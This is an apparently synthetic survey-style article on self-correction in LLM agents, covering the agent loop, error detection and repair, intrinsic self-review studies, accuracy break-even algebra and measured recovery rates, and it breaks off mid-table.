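# Self-correction in LLM agents operating in changing digital environments, and when it fails

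## What is self-correction in an AI agent, and what counts as a changing environment?

An LLM agent is a large language model that works towards a goal by taking actions in software and reading the results. It may click through a website, run commands in a terminal or change records in a company's database, often for dozens of steps with nobody watching. Some of those steps will be wrong, and an agent self-corrects when it detects, locates and repairs its own errors without help from a person or another system. Errors are more serious here than in a chat because an agent's actions, such as making a payment, take effect without a person having to act on them first.

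### The agent loop

The usual design goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which let a language model alternate between thoughts and actions. An action, such as a Wikipedia search, went out to the environment and produced an observation. A thought was free text in which the model could break up the goal, track its progress or revise its plan. It changed nothing outside the model and brought back no new information. Thoughts, actions and observations all went into one growing record, which the model read before each new step.

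The observations helped the model avoid inventing facts. Yao and colleagues hand-checked a sample of failed runs by Google's PaLM-540B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and for none when it could also search. But the loop created another problem, because the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Reasoning errors, which include this repetition, made up 47% of the loop's failures, and another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful. It is less clear how much the thoughts themselves contribute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the method's success on household-chore games to the close resemblance between the prompt's worked examples and the test tasks.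 Most current agents still run some version of the loop.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop down compactly. The trajectory after step $t$ is

$$\tau_{\leq t} = (o_0, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \ldots, (r_t, a_t, o_t)),$$

where $o_0$ is the first observation and each later step adds some reasoning $r$, an action $a$ and the observation $o$ that followed. The agent then draws its next action from its policy $\pi$, given the goal $g$ and that record: $a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t})$. Apart from what training has put into the policy, then, the agent has only the goal and the trajectory to go on. If an observation left something out, or an early piece of reasoning was false, the next action starts from there.

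A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The program that turns it into an agent is called the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists the harness's parts: the agent loop, a sandbox that runs the actions, a layer that reads and writes memory, logic for retries and recovery, and sometimes the coordination of several sub-agents. If a web request times out and the harness automatically resends it, the model may never receive the error. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question how much of an agent's ability to sustain long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness, so a result on self-correction should be attributed to the two together.

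### Errors and failures

An error is a wrong step or state during a task, while a failure is a task that ends without its goal being met. Errors often lead to failures, but an agent can pass a task's test with an error still in place, or correct the error and still fail. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) observed both cases in *SecondChance*. They collected real mistakes from agents' attempts at tasks, restored the software to its state just after each mistake, and had 12 models continue from there. In AppWorld, a simulated suite of everyday apps, ten open-weight models produced 84 continuations that passed the task's own test, but 40 of these left the original error in place. In some of those 40, a duplicate payment remained in the account. In simulated customer service, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten errors when given a repair plan, but the customer's goal was still unmet in all ten cases.

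The number of finished tasks is therefore a poor measure of self-correction. An agent can finish a task without repairing the damage, or repair it properly and then fail for another reason.

### Detection, location and repair

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, an early survey by Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), compared correction to medicine, with a critic that diagnoses the faulty output and a refiner that treats it. For agents, it helps to split diagnosis into detecting an error and locating its cause, because an agent can have good evidence that something is wrong without being able to identify which of its last thirty steps caused it. Detection, location and repair are then three separate stages, and any one of them can fail while the other two work.

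In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) found that an agent often failed to detect problems it could repair. Their agents wrote programs that played arcade games, scaled a simulated online service or compiled a daily report, along with checks meant to flag trouble. The programs then ran with no model watching while the experimenters changed the environment. The checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, here running on GPT-6.1-sol, missed 52% to 89% of the resulting task failures in four of five domains, but caught all eight in the fifth, a survival game. When the experimenters called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 undetected failures in the game Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in the reports.

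The effect of locating the mistake is harder to isolate. Dokme and colleagues came close by running every model four times from the same mistake: with no help, with a notice that some earlier action was wrong, with the exact action pointed out, and with a repair plan. On 38 mistakes from simulated telecom and banking service, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 9, 11, 14 and 16. The rise from 11 to 14 would be expected if the model sometimes accepts that it made an error and can fix it, but cannot find it. But three extra corrections from single runs are weak evidence, and another experiment suggests that location is seldom the only thing missing. In *Agent System Operations* (2026), an automatic locator identified the exact faulty step in all 72 faulty trajectories, but this rescued only two more runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

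Finding the error also means finding its cause, which may not be where the problem first appeared. Suppose an agent runs a hotel search before the step that supplies the travel dates, and the search returns nothing. If the agent blames the search tool, it has mistaken the symptom for the cause and will probably call the tool again. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) scores whether agents can tell the two apart in tasks where they run several tool calls at once. Every model tested scored higher on diagnosis than on revising the plan afterwards. On the easier set, GPT-5.2 scored 82 out of 100 for diagnosis and 41 for revision. The two scales reward different things (the revision score also penalises wasted steps), so the size of the gap means little, but its direction fits the other evidence.

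Most models in Dokme and colleagues' customer-service tests failed at repair. Eleven corrected nothing when unaided, after a notice, or even when told exactly which action was wrong. Some of them made corrections only when given a plan. Agents in command-line terminals do better, but they still miss some errors and fail to repair others that they catch. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed ten agents from their first complete solution onwards. The agents ran some check in 99.5% of cases. They caught 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they caught. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly three in ten wrong solutions both caught and fixed.

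The stages of self-correction are not always separately visible in a trajectory. Of the 725 errors that agents resolved in Duan and colleagues' data, 172 show no visible moment of recognition. In one example, an agent switches back and forth between two product pages although it already has enough information to choose, then chooses the right one without any visible diagnosis of the loop. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a repair. Duan and colleagues count a valid alternative route as recovery, while *MASIF* (2026), a study of systems with several cooperating agents, classifies such routes separately as workarounds. In that study, agents repaired 20.3% of local errors themselves and worked around another 14.3%. Comparing recovery rates across studies therefore requires checking which definition each study uses.

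### Where the evidence comes from, and how long the lesson lasts

Self-correction can be intrinsic or use external feedback. In intrinsic self-correction, the model only rereads its own work; in ReAct's terms, it produces another thought. With external feedback, the model receives information from outside itself, such as a test result, an error message or a changed screen. Agents receive external feedback at nearly every step, which is the main reason to expect them to correct themselves better than a chatbot that has been asked whether it is sure.

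However, feedback can be useless or misleading. In one of the mistakes Dokme and colleagues collected, an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line and the software returns a success message. The message is accurate, since roaming is now on, but it doesn't indicate whether this was the right line. Tools also break. Mazumder and Lia (2026) point out in *AgentCheck* that most evaluations assume working tools, while in actual use a tool may time out or return a week-old value.

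The other distinction is between correcting an error within one task and learning from it for later tasks. Duan and colleagues call the first self-recovery, in which the agent resolves the error through its own later reasoning and actions in the same attempt. Learning between tasks requires the harness to store something, such as a written lesson or a revised program, and stored experience can also carry mistakes into later tasks. The Codex repairs described above are an example of learning between tasks, because they changed the program for its next runs but did not fix the runs that had already gone wrong.

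### Three kinds of change

Software can differ from what an agent expects for at least three reasons.

- The world moves during the task: the last seat at the displayed fare sells while the agent is typing the passenger's name.
- The interface or tool differs from what the agent learned: a university's registration system now places students in a queue first and promotes them to a course afterwards.
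- The agent's own actions have altered the state: the customer's account now has roaming switched on for the wrong line.

Each case needs a different remedy. When a seat sells, the agent is left with a stale state, meaning an outdated picture of the environment. The agent can fix this by checking the page again, provided it has some reason to check.

Looking again helps much less when an agent's knowledge of the procedure is out of date, because the page loads correctly but the old routine no longer fits it. The registration example comes from *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), a benchmark that schedules 26 changes across 18 environments. In its railway-ticketing environment, new train services with their own seat inventories replace the old ones, so a remembered service becomes useless. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an earlier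 benchmark with subtler drift, in which the names, inputs and behaviour of tools change over time without warning to the agent. Some changes break nothing. One set of updates in *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) adds shortcut tools to an online shop for data that used to take several lookups, and an agent with old habits would keep doing the separate lookups. Agents can't solve the problem by discarding everything they have learned, either. *EvoArena* (2026), which versions software, codebases and user preferences, tests whether agents adapt to what is new while keeping the behaviour that still works.

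The eleven models could not fix a mistake even after someone had pointed to it, which suggests that changes of the third kind are not the easiest to trace, even though the agent's own trajectory contains the action that caused the trouble. Unlike the other two kinds, these changes also raise the question of whether the agent should restore the previous state or continue from the altered one.

### Distribution shift and partial observability

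One reason these situations are hard is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. A redesigned website can cause it, but it can also occur when the software stays the same. Luo and colleagues describe a common training method in which a stronger model solves tasks and checks its own solutions, and a smaller model learns to check its work from the transcripts. In use, the smaller model has to check its own solutions, which contain mistakes the stronger model would not have made. Luo and colleagues instead had the smaller model produce the solution and the stronger one take over to check and repair it. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, three Qwen3.5 models trained this way beat versions trained on the stronger model's full transcripts by 4.5 to 8.6 percentage points.

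Partial observability means that the agent sees only part of the true state. A screenshot shows one window and the visible part of one page, but not what a bank's server has recorded or what a colleague changed a minute ago in the same spreadsheet. The agent has to fill in the rest from memory and inference. Sometimes the missing part is the one that matters, as in Cao and colleagues' report-writing tasks, where a program could not observe whether its finished report was correct.

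Better training can narrow a distribution shift, but even a perfectly trained agent would have to find hidden facts by checking its environment or asking.

### A flight search from start to finish

Duan and colleagues give an example that illustrates most of this. It comes from a collection in which agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. The agent is searching for a flight on the Delta Air Lines website. At step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the form's departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, there. It recognises the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopens Delta's site and resumes the search. The error lasts five steps, compared with a median of two for the desktop tasks in the study.

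The agent could not have found the error by rereading step 4, because typing "SEA" is what a sensible plan for this task calls for. Only the screen shows where the letters went, so the correction depended on external feedback. The agent also had to deal with a change it had caused, since the need to reopen Delta suggests that the browser had left the site.

If the agent had failed to detect the problem, it would have moved on to the destination and date as though the departure airport were set. The site might then have searched from its default airport and returned flights from the wrong city. Nothing on the results page would have looked like an error, and the agent could have reported a fare from it.

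If the agent had failed only to locate the error, it would have seen that the departure field was empty but blamed something else, such as a slow page or a faulty autocomplete menu. It would then probably type "SEA" again. As long as the address bar stayed selected, the letters would keep going there, and the agent would be in the kind of repetitive loop that Yao and colleagues found in 2022.

If the repair had failed instead, the agent would have known that it had typed into the address bar but still had no working search. It might have pressed the back button and lost the form, or clicked beside the departure field a second time. The agent recognised the error two steps after its first wrong click and repaired it three steps later. Across Duan and colleagues' data, the time from recognition to repair varies more than the time it takes to recognise the error. The repair at step 8 fixed only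 the local error. The agent was back on Delta's site, but it still had to resume its query and find a flight.

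## Can a language model correct itself without outside evidence?

The agent in the flight search found its error because the screen showed where the letters had gone. But if an agent misreads the user's request or adds up three fares wrongly, no page changes and no error message appears, so the agent can only reread its own work, which is called intrinsic self-correction. Researchers have mostly studied this on maths, logic and general-knowledge questions, because a known answer lets them score a model before and after it reviews its work.

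### Early optimism and the answer key

The best-known early method is Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), in which one model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it using the criticism. The hope was that recognising an error would be easier than avoiding it, and the first results looked good. On CommonGen-Hard, which requires the model to write text that includes a long list of given words, Self-Refine raised the score from 44 to 67.

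Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced much of that gain to the critique prompt, which described the task more fully than the prompt for the first draft. When they moved the full instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 82, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.

Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in two other methods from that year, RCI and Reflexion. Both used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never changed an answer that was already right. With this method of stopping, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Someone who already has the answers has little reason to ask the model, and when they took the answers away, the gains disappeared.

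| Model | GSM8K, first answer (%) | GSM8K, after two reviews (%) | CommonSenseQA, first answer (%) | CommonSenseQA, after two reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, since every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test. Still, no model scored higher on either test after reviewing its answers than before. The researchers tried three different wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, but neither model improved. They think GPT-3.5's accuracy collapsed on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often sound relevant to the question, so asking the model to look for problems was enough to push it towards one of them.

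Reviewing answers also takes extra model calls. Those calls could instead be used for self-consistency, which means asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. On GSM8K, with both methods using nine responses per question, GPT-3.5 scored 88.2% with self-consistency and 83.0% when three copies of the model criticised one another's answers.

### Finding an error and fixing it

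Huang and colleagues concluded that models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested this by separating finding an error from fixing it. They had Google's PaLM 2 solve puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, step by step, and marked the first wrong step in each solution. Five models then tried to find that step. GPT-4 did best but was right only 52.9% of the time, even though human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were.

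Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of each mistake and had it redo its solution from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted from a random step. Even with the location, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every type of puzzle.

The result also carries over poorly to agents, as the failures of most models in Dokme and colleagues' customer-service tests showed. A model can replace faulty reasoning, but if an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, roaming stays on even after the agent recognises the mistake.

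By mid-2024 there were enough conflicting papers for a critical survey. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself improves its answers on general tasks. They did find conditions under which correction works:

- The task offers reliable external feedback, such as the result of running a program.
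- The model has had large-scale training in correction, which "What makes self-correction more reliable?" takes up.
- The answer splits into parts that the model can check separately, such as the items in a list.

Kamoi and colleagues also argue that a fair test must start from the best answer the model could have given. Self-Refine doesn't meet this standard because its first prompt is weak. Neither does a system that searches the web only during its review, because it could have searched before answering.

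### When a round of review helps

A little algebra explains why the same review can help one model and harm another. Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly. During a review, it fixes a share $\alpha$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $\beta$ of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-\beta) + (1-a)\alpha.$$

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that the model fixes. Accuracy rises when $(1-a)\alpha$ is larger than $a\beta$, which is the same as

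$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Setting $a' = a$ gives the break-even accuracy, $a^* = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Below it a review helps, and above it a review does harm.

Suppose a model fixes 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, so that $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.05$ and the break-even accuracy is about 0.857. If it starts at 60% accuracy, reviewing its answers raises that to $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.69$. If it starts at 90%, reviewing lowers its accuracy to $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.885$. The model reviews equally well in both cases, but in the second it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

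Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same rule and calculates how quickly the requirement grows with accuracy. To avoid losing accuracy, a model that starts at 75% must fix wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones, and a model that starts at 95% must fix them at nineteen times that rate. If the 95% model spoils more than about 5% of its right answers, it will lose accuracy even if it fixes every error. On one type of puzzle used by Tyen and colleagues, for example, redoing solutions from the known mistake would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8% for a model that started there.

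Most papers report only the accuracy before and after a review, which doesn't show how often the model fixed wrong answers or spoiled right ones. Reitich worked backwards from Huang and colleagues' result for GPT-4, which went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one review. The model could have spoiled eight right answers and fixed none, or spoiled seventeen and fixed all nine of its errors.

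Reitich also measured spoilage directly in code by having an open-weight model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them. At that rate, a model whose programs pass 90% of the time would need to fix about 71% of the failing ones to keep its pass rate from falling. Adding material from another model to the prompt raised the number of broken programs to 100.

Repeating the review doesn't remove the limit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, give a formula for accuracy after $t$ rounds. In the notation used here, it is

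$$a_t = a^* - (1-\alpha-\beta)^t(a^* - a_0),$$

where $a_0$ is the starting accuracy. In the worked example, each round closes 35% of the remaining distance to 85.7%, whether the model starts above or below it. This assumes that both rates stay constant, which is probably too generous, since the first round should remove the easiest errors. The formula also shows why the answer key helped so much in the early studies. An outside check that protects every right answer brings $\beta$ to zero and raises the ceiling to 100%. When Yang and colleagues simulated such a check, accuracy rose past the ceiling for ordinary self-correction.

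*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, April 2026) measured both rates on newer models, using GSM8K, the harder MATH problems and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several steps of reasoning. Only models that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones avoided losing accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 was among the models that got worse.

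Liu and Meng then prompted GPT-4o-mini to verify its answers before revising them. This cut its spoilage rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The gain was small because the model still fixed very few errors. Liu and Meng suggest that prompts can stop a model from spoiling correct answers, but that getting it to fix more wrong ones probably requires training.

Other recent work tries to limit the damage in similar ways. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) instructs the critic to report an error only if it can identify a specific factual mistake or logical fallacy. *CyberCorrect* (2026) adds a rule for stopping once the answer is stable, whereas many systems run for a fixed number of rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models failed to recognise their correct answers and made them wrong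 over repeated rounds.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

The worked example uses the same $\alpha$ for weak and strong models. But if stronger models already avoid easy mistakes, their remaining errors may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) argues for this and calls it the "accuracy-correction paradox". In its experiment, three models each attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and then reviewed their wrong answers.

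| Model | Accuracy (%) | Errors | Errors fixed | 95% confidence interval for the share fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0 | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6–35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 22–37 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4 | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 20–34 |

The paradox rests on DeepSeek's 30 errors, of which it fixed five. Fixing eight would have matched GPT-3.5's correction rate. The confidence intervals also overlap widely. The three models come from different companies and differ in much more than accuracy. If a few of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong or ambiguous, they would make up a larger share of 30 apparent errors than of 168, making the strongest model look worse at correction than it is.

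Li explains the pattern with an "error depth hypothesis". Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. Most of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading the problem or faulty logic, which are plausibly harder to fix by rereading. However, the models classified their own errors, and they may not do this reliably. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong.

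Haiku nevertheless fixed 29%, which suggests that some "corrections" are simply second attempts that happen to come out right. DeepSeek fixed eight errors instead of five when given hints about their location, although the paper's abstract says that such hints hurt all the models. GPT-3.5 and Haiku did get worse, but they were using their own hints, and a wrong location could easily mislead a model. Their results are therefore consistent with Tyen and colleagues' finding that the true location helps.

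The hypothesis may still be right, but three models are too few to establish it. It also isn't needed to explain why accurate models gain so little from self-review, because the break-even rule explains this even if their errors are no harder to fix.

### Did reasoning models change this?

Huang and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" along the way, but these phrases alone are not evidence of self-correction. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counted how often such checking changed the answer.

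Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They used another model to mark each place where a possible final answer appeared, and treated the text between two such places as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer into a right one.

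The 2% figure understates how well reflection works, because many reflections followed an answer that was already right. The change in accuracy is a better measure. Reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and made up 17% to 48% of the text the models generated. That is a small gain for so much text, but Huang and colleagues' models mostly lost accuracy.

The gain may be larger on hard problems. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school maths competition, fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the small detector that decided when to stop mistook intermediate results for answers. The study's definition also excludes some self-correction, because if a model notices and fixes a mistake halfway through a derivation, before its first full answer, Kang and colleagues count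 that as part of the first try.

Reflection may help more during training. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on solutions that contained either one possible answer or six. The versions trained on six answers scored about 4 points higher, but nearly all the improvement came from better first answers.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, also found that models rarely improved an answer by checking it afterwards. DeepSeek-R1 fixed five wrong answers this way, all by changing the format. Another reasoning model, QwQ, fixed none and made three correct answers wrong. The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct itself and cut the reasoning off after the wrong answer. When they prompted the model to diagnose the cause, consider alternatives and change its strategy, it corrected 43 of them.

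That is the most encouraging result here, but all 62 answers were known to be wrong, so the experiment estimates $\alpha$ only on selected failures and does not estimate $\beta$. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% on the study's larger set of AIME problems. At that accuracy, a prompt that fixed 69% of errors would still lower the overall score if it spoiled more than about 10% of right answers. The same study found more effective self-monitoring in the newer MiniMax-M2, so the weakness may not be permanent.

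Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, introduced CorrectBench, which tests correction methods on commonsense questions, maths and code. They found that these methods can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. Some of the methods use external feedback or extra training, so this doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues. Models that Tie and colleagues class as reasoning models gained little and took much longer. Asking a model to reason step by step was often competitive with the correction methods.

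Liu and Meng's results are also mixed, as o3-mini improved and GPT-5 got worse. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026) suggests that models still have trouble judging answers. GPT-5.4-mini made eight attempts at each of 86 AIME problems and then had to pick its best answer. At least one attempt was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a right one on only 41.9%. It achieved 36% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought, and Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43%. At least on these problems, the results give little support to the early hope that recognising a right answer would be easier than producing one.

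### The same error under another label

Models tend to overlook errors in their own reasoning that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot and studies it by planting errors, because capable models make too few on their own for systematic tests. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the blind spot comes from how the harness presents text to the model, rather than from an inability to check its own work.

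A harness labels each message with its source, such as the user, a tool or the model itself. Chen, Su and colleagues inserted a false claim into a model's own reasoning, for example that 5 × 16 = 96, and kept the cases in which the model carried on without objecting. They then asked the model to check its reasoning. In one condition, the claim appeared only in the model's reasoning. In the others, the harness also presented an identical copy as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. A separate model judged whether the response explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

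Changing the label raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the false arithmetic in its own reasoning, but flagged it 87% of the time when it appeared as a memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93%. The best label varied, and the calculator label barely helped Llama on arithmetic. Some reasoning models had little room to improve because they already flagged most errors without relabelling. Gpt-oss-20B flagged 77%, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged all of them in a smaller check.

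The copy seems to do more than show the model where to look, since repeating the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points. Telling the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made it flag fewer of them. The source label accounts for only part of the effect. Enclosing the claim in neutral tags, with no source attached, raised Qwen's rate from 17% to 40%, and labelling it as a memory raised it to 70%. Setting a claim apart from the surrounding reasoning seems to make it easier for the model to reject.

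Each setting had only 30 trials, all with planted errors that the model had already overlooked once, so the percentages don't show how often models miss errors in ordinary use. They also count only explicit flagging, and a model can ignore a false claim, recalculate and still answer correctly. When Chen, Su and colleagues scored final answers instead, they found no significant change. A separate test suggests that labels can affect answers too. On problems it had previously solved, Qwen adopted a false claim from its own reasoning about 83% of the time, but at most 3% of the time when the claim came under an outside label. Adding an instruction to trust the memory without checking raised the outside-label rate to 70%.

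For an agent, this would make a false inference in its own earlier reasoning more dangerous than the same falsehood in a user's message. Relabelling is a difficult remedy, however, because the harness must first identify which claim to relabel. In Tyen and colleagues' puzzles, even GPT-4 found the faulty step only about half the time. Agents that can run checks have another way to find faulty steps, discussed in "How often do agents recover from their own mistakes in real software?".

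## How often do agents recover from their own mistakes in real software?

Agents in real software correct their own mistakes more often than models that can only reread their answers. Measured recovery rates still vary widely, from less than one in five errors to more than half. Much of this variation comes from differences in which errors the researchers counted.

### Errors on the desktop and the web

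Duan and colleagues marked every error they found in finished agent runs. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 runs from existing collections. In 986 of them, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 browsed the web, edited documents and spreadsheets, or worked across several desktop applications. In the other 273, an agent using GPT-5 operated websites. By late 2026, all four models were well behind the best available.

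Two newer models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled the trajectories independently. For each error, they recorded where it began, where the agent recognised it (if visible), where the agent resolved it, and what observable condition would show that it was gone. Three researchers then checked every label. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole trajectory and discussed it until they agreed. They could see the models' labels throughout, which may have swayed some of their judgements.

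This produced 1,403 errors. Agents resolved 659 of the 1,202 desktop errors (54.8%) and 66 of the 201 web errors (32.8%). The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but a few took far longer, up to 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web.

The gap between desktop and web is hard to interpret because the web runs used a different model and harness. The web records also lack screenshots. The annotators counted a web error as resolved only when later feedback or page data confirmed it, so they may have missed repairs that a screenshot would have shown.

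Among the desktop agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 65.9% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 60.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 45.6%. On the tasks where all three made errors, Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate was still about 20 percentage points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so easier tasks don't explain the whole gap. But a recovery rate doesn't account for how many errors an agent makes. Kimi made 271 errors in 343 runs, while Sonnet 4.5 made 343 in 339. Kimi therefore left slightly fewer errors unresolved per run (0.31 against 0.35) despite its lower recovery rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left about one per run.

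Duan and colleagues also looked at errors that agents made after resolving an earlier one. Agents resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type as the first, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. The researchers suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. The gap could also be a selection effect, because an error type enters the same-type comparison only after the agent has resolved it once, which favours types that are easy to resolve. In the same-type cases, resolving the first error also hadn't stopped the agent from making another like it.

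### Does recovery make the task succeed?

In ReInBench, 727 trajectories contain at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they resolved every error, 18.0% where they resolved only some, and 20.6% where they resolved none. Several other factors could produce these differences, so they don't establish that full recovery triples the chance of success.

Easy tasks make errors easier to fix and are also easier to finish. Stronger models are better at both fixing errors and finishing tasks, and the figures pool models of different strength. A run with a single error can't be a partial recovery, so every run in the 18.0% group had at least two errors, which may be why that group did no better than the group that resolved nothing. An agent that gets stuck on an error until it runs out of steps has both failed to recover and failed the task, and counting this single event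 as two outcomes creates a correlation.

An ordinary run can't answer the causal question of what would have happened otherwise. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with paired runs. The agent, Qwen3-14B, did household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based game. Partway through a task, the harness showed it an out-of-date observation or hid the observation altogether. The researchers then continued the run twice from exactly the same state, once with no help and once after the harness had fetched a fresh observation.

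Comparing the two endings separates rescues, where the task fails without the refresh and succeeds with it, from harms, where the reverse happens. The average effect is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, so a small average can hide many rescues and harms. If a refresh rescued ten runs in a hundred and ruined seven, success would rise by three percentage points, the same as if it rescued three and ruined none. Xiao and colleagues found that a refresh could rescue or ruin a run, depending on the error, the timing and the run itself.

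That experiment tests help from the harness, and it uses a small model in a simple game. Dokme and colleagues test more directly whether correcting an agent's error gets the task done. For 18 errors in simulated applications, they compared giving agents a repair plan with giving them the exact corrective commands. The commands raised the share of errors corrected by 14.4 percentage points, but raised the share of complete recoveries, in which the agent also finishes the task, by only 3.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

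Even so, the ReInBench figures are useful for deciding when to step in. Agents resolve many errors within a few steps, so a person or monitor that interrupts at every mistake will often do so unnecessarily. Duan and colleagues therefore trained a system to predict which errors need help, a problem discussed in "What makes self-correction more reliable?"

### Checking a solution in a terminal

Another way to get around differences in task difficulty is to compare an agent's work before and after the agent checks it, within one run. Luo and colleagues did this for ten agents on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each agent attempted every task three times, using the same simple harness, whose standard prompt doesn't tell the model to test its work.

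Three models, including GLM-5.2, which was also one of the ten agents, read each trajectory and marked the earliest point at which a complete solution existed, whether or not it was correct. Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the benchmark's official test, without showing the agent the result. This showed whether the solution was right when the agent began to check it. Of the replays, 98% gave a usable answer. The marking is less certain, because on 20 trajectories that people had reviewed, the three models' labels were fully correct 77% to 87% of the time. The researchers therefore used a majority vote.

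In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that adding two numbers gives the same result in either order. Its first full proof applied one step in the wrong direction. The agent ran the proof through Coq, a proof-checking program, which rejected it and reported the faulty line. The agent replaced the step and ran Coq again, which accepted the proof.

As noted earlier, agents on average ran some check in 99.53% of cases, caught 61.43% of wrong solutions and repaired 49.36% of those they caught, but results differ greatly between models. The table shows six of the ten agents, with all figures as percentages.

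| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions caught | Caught errors repaired | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
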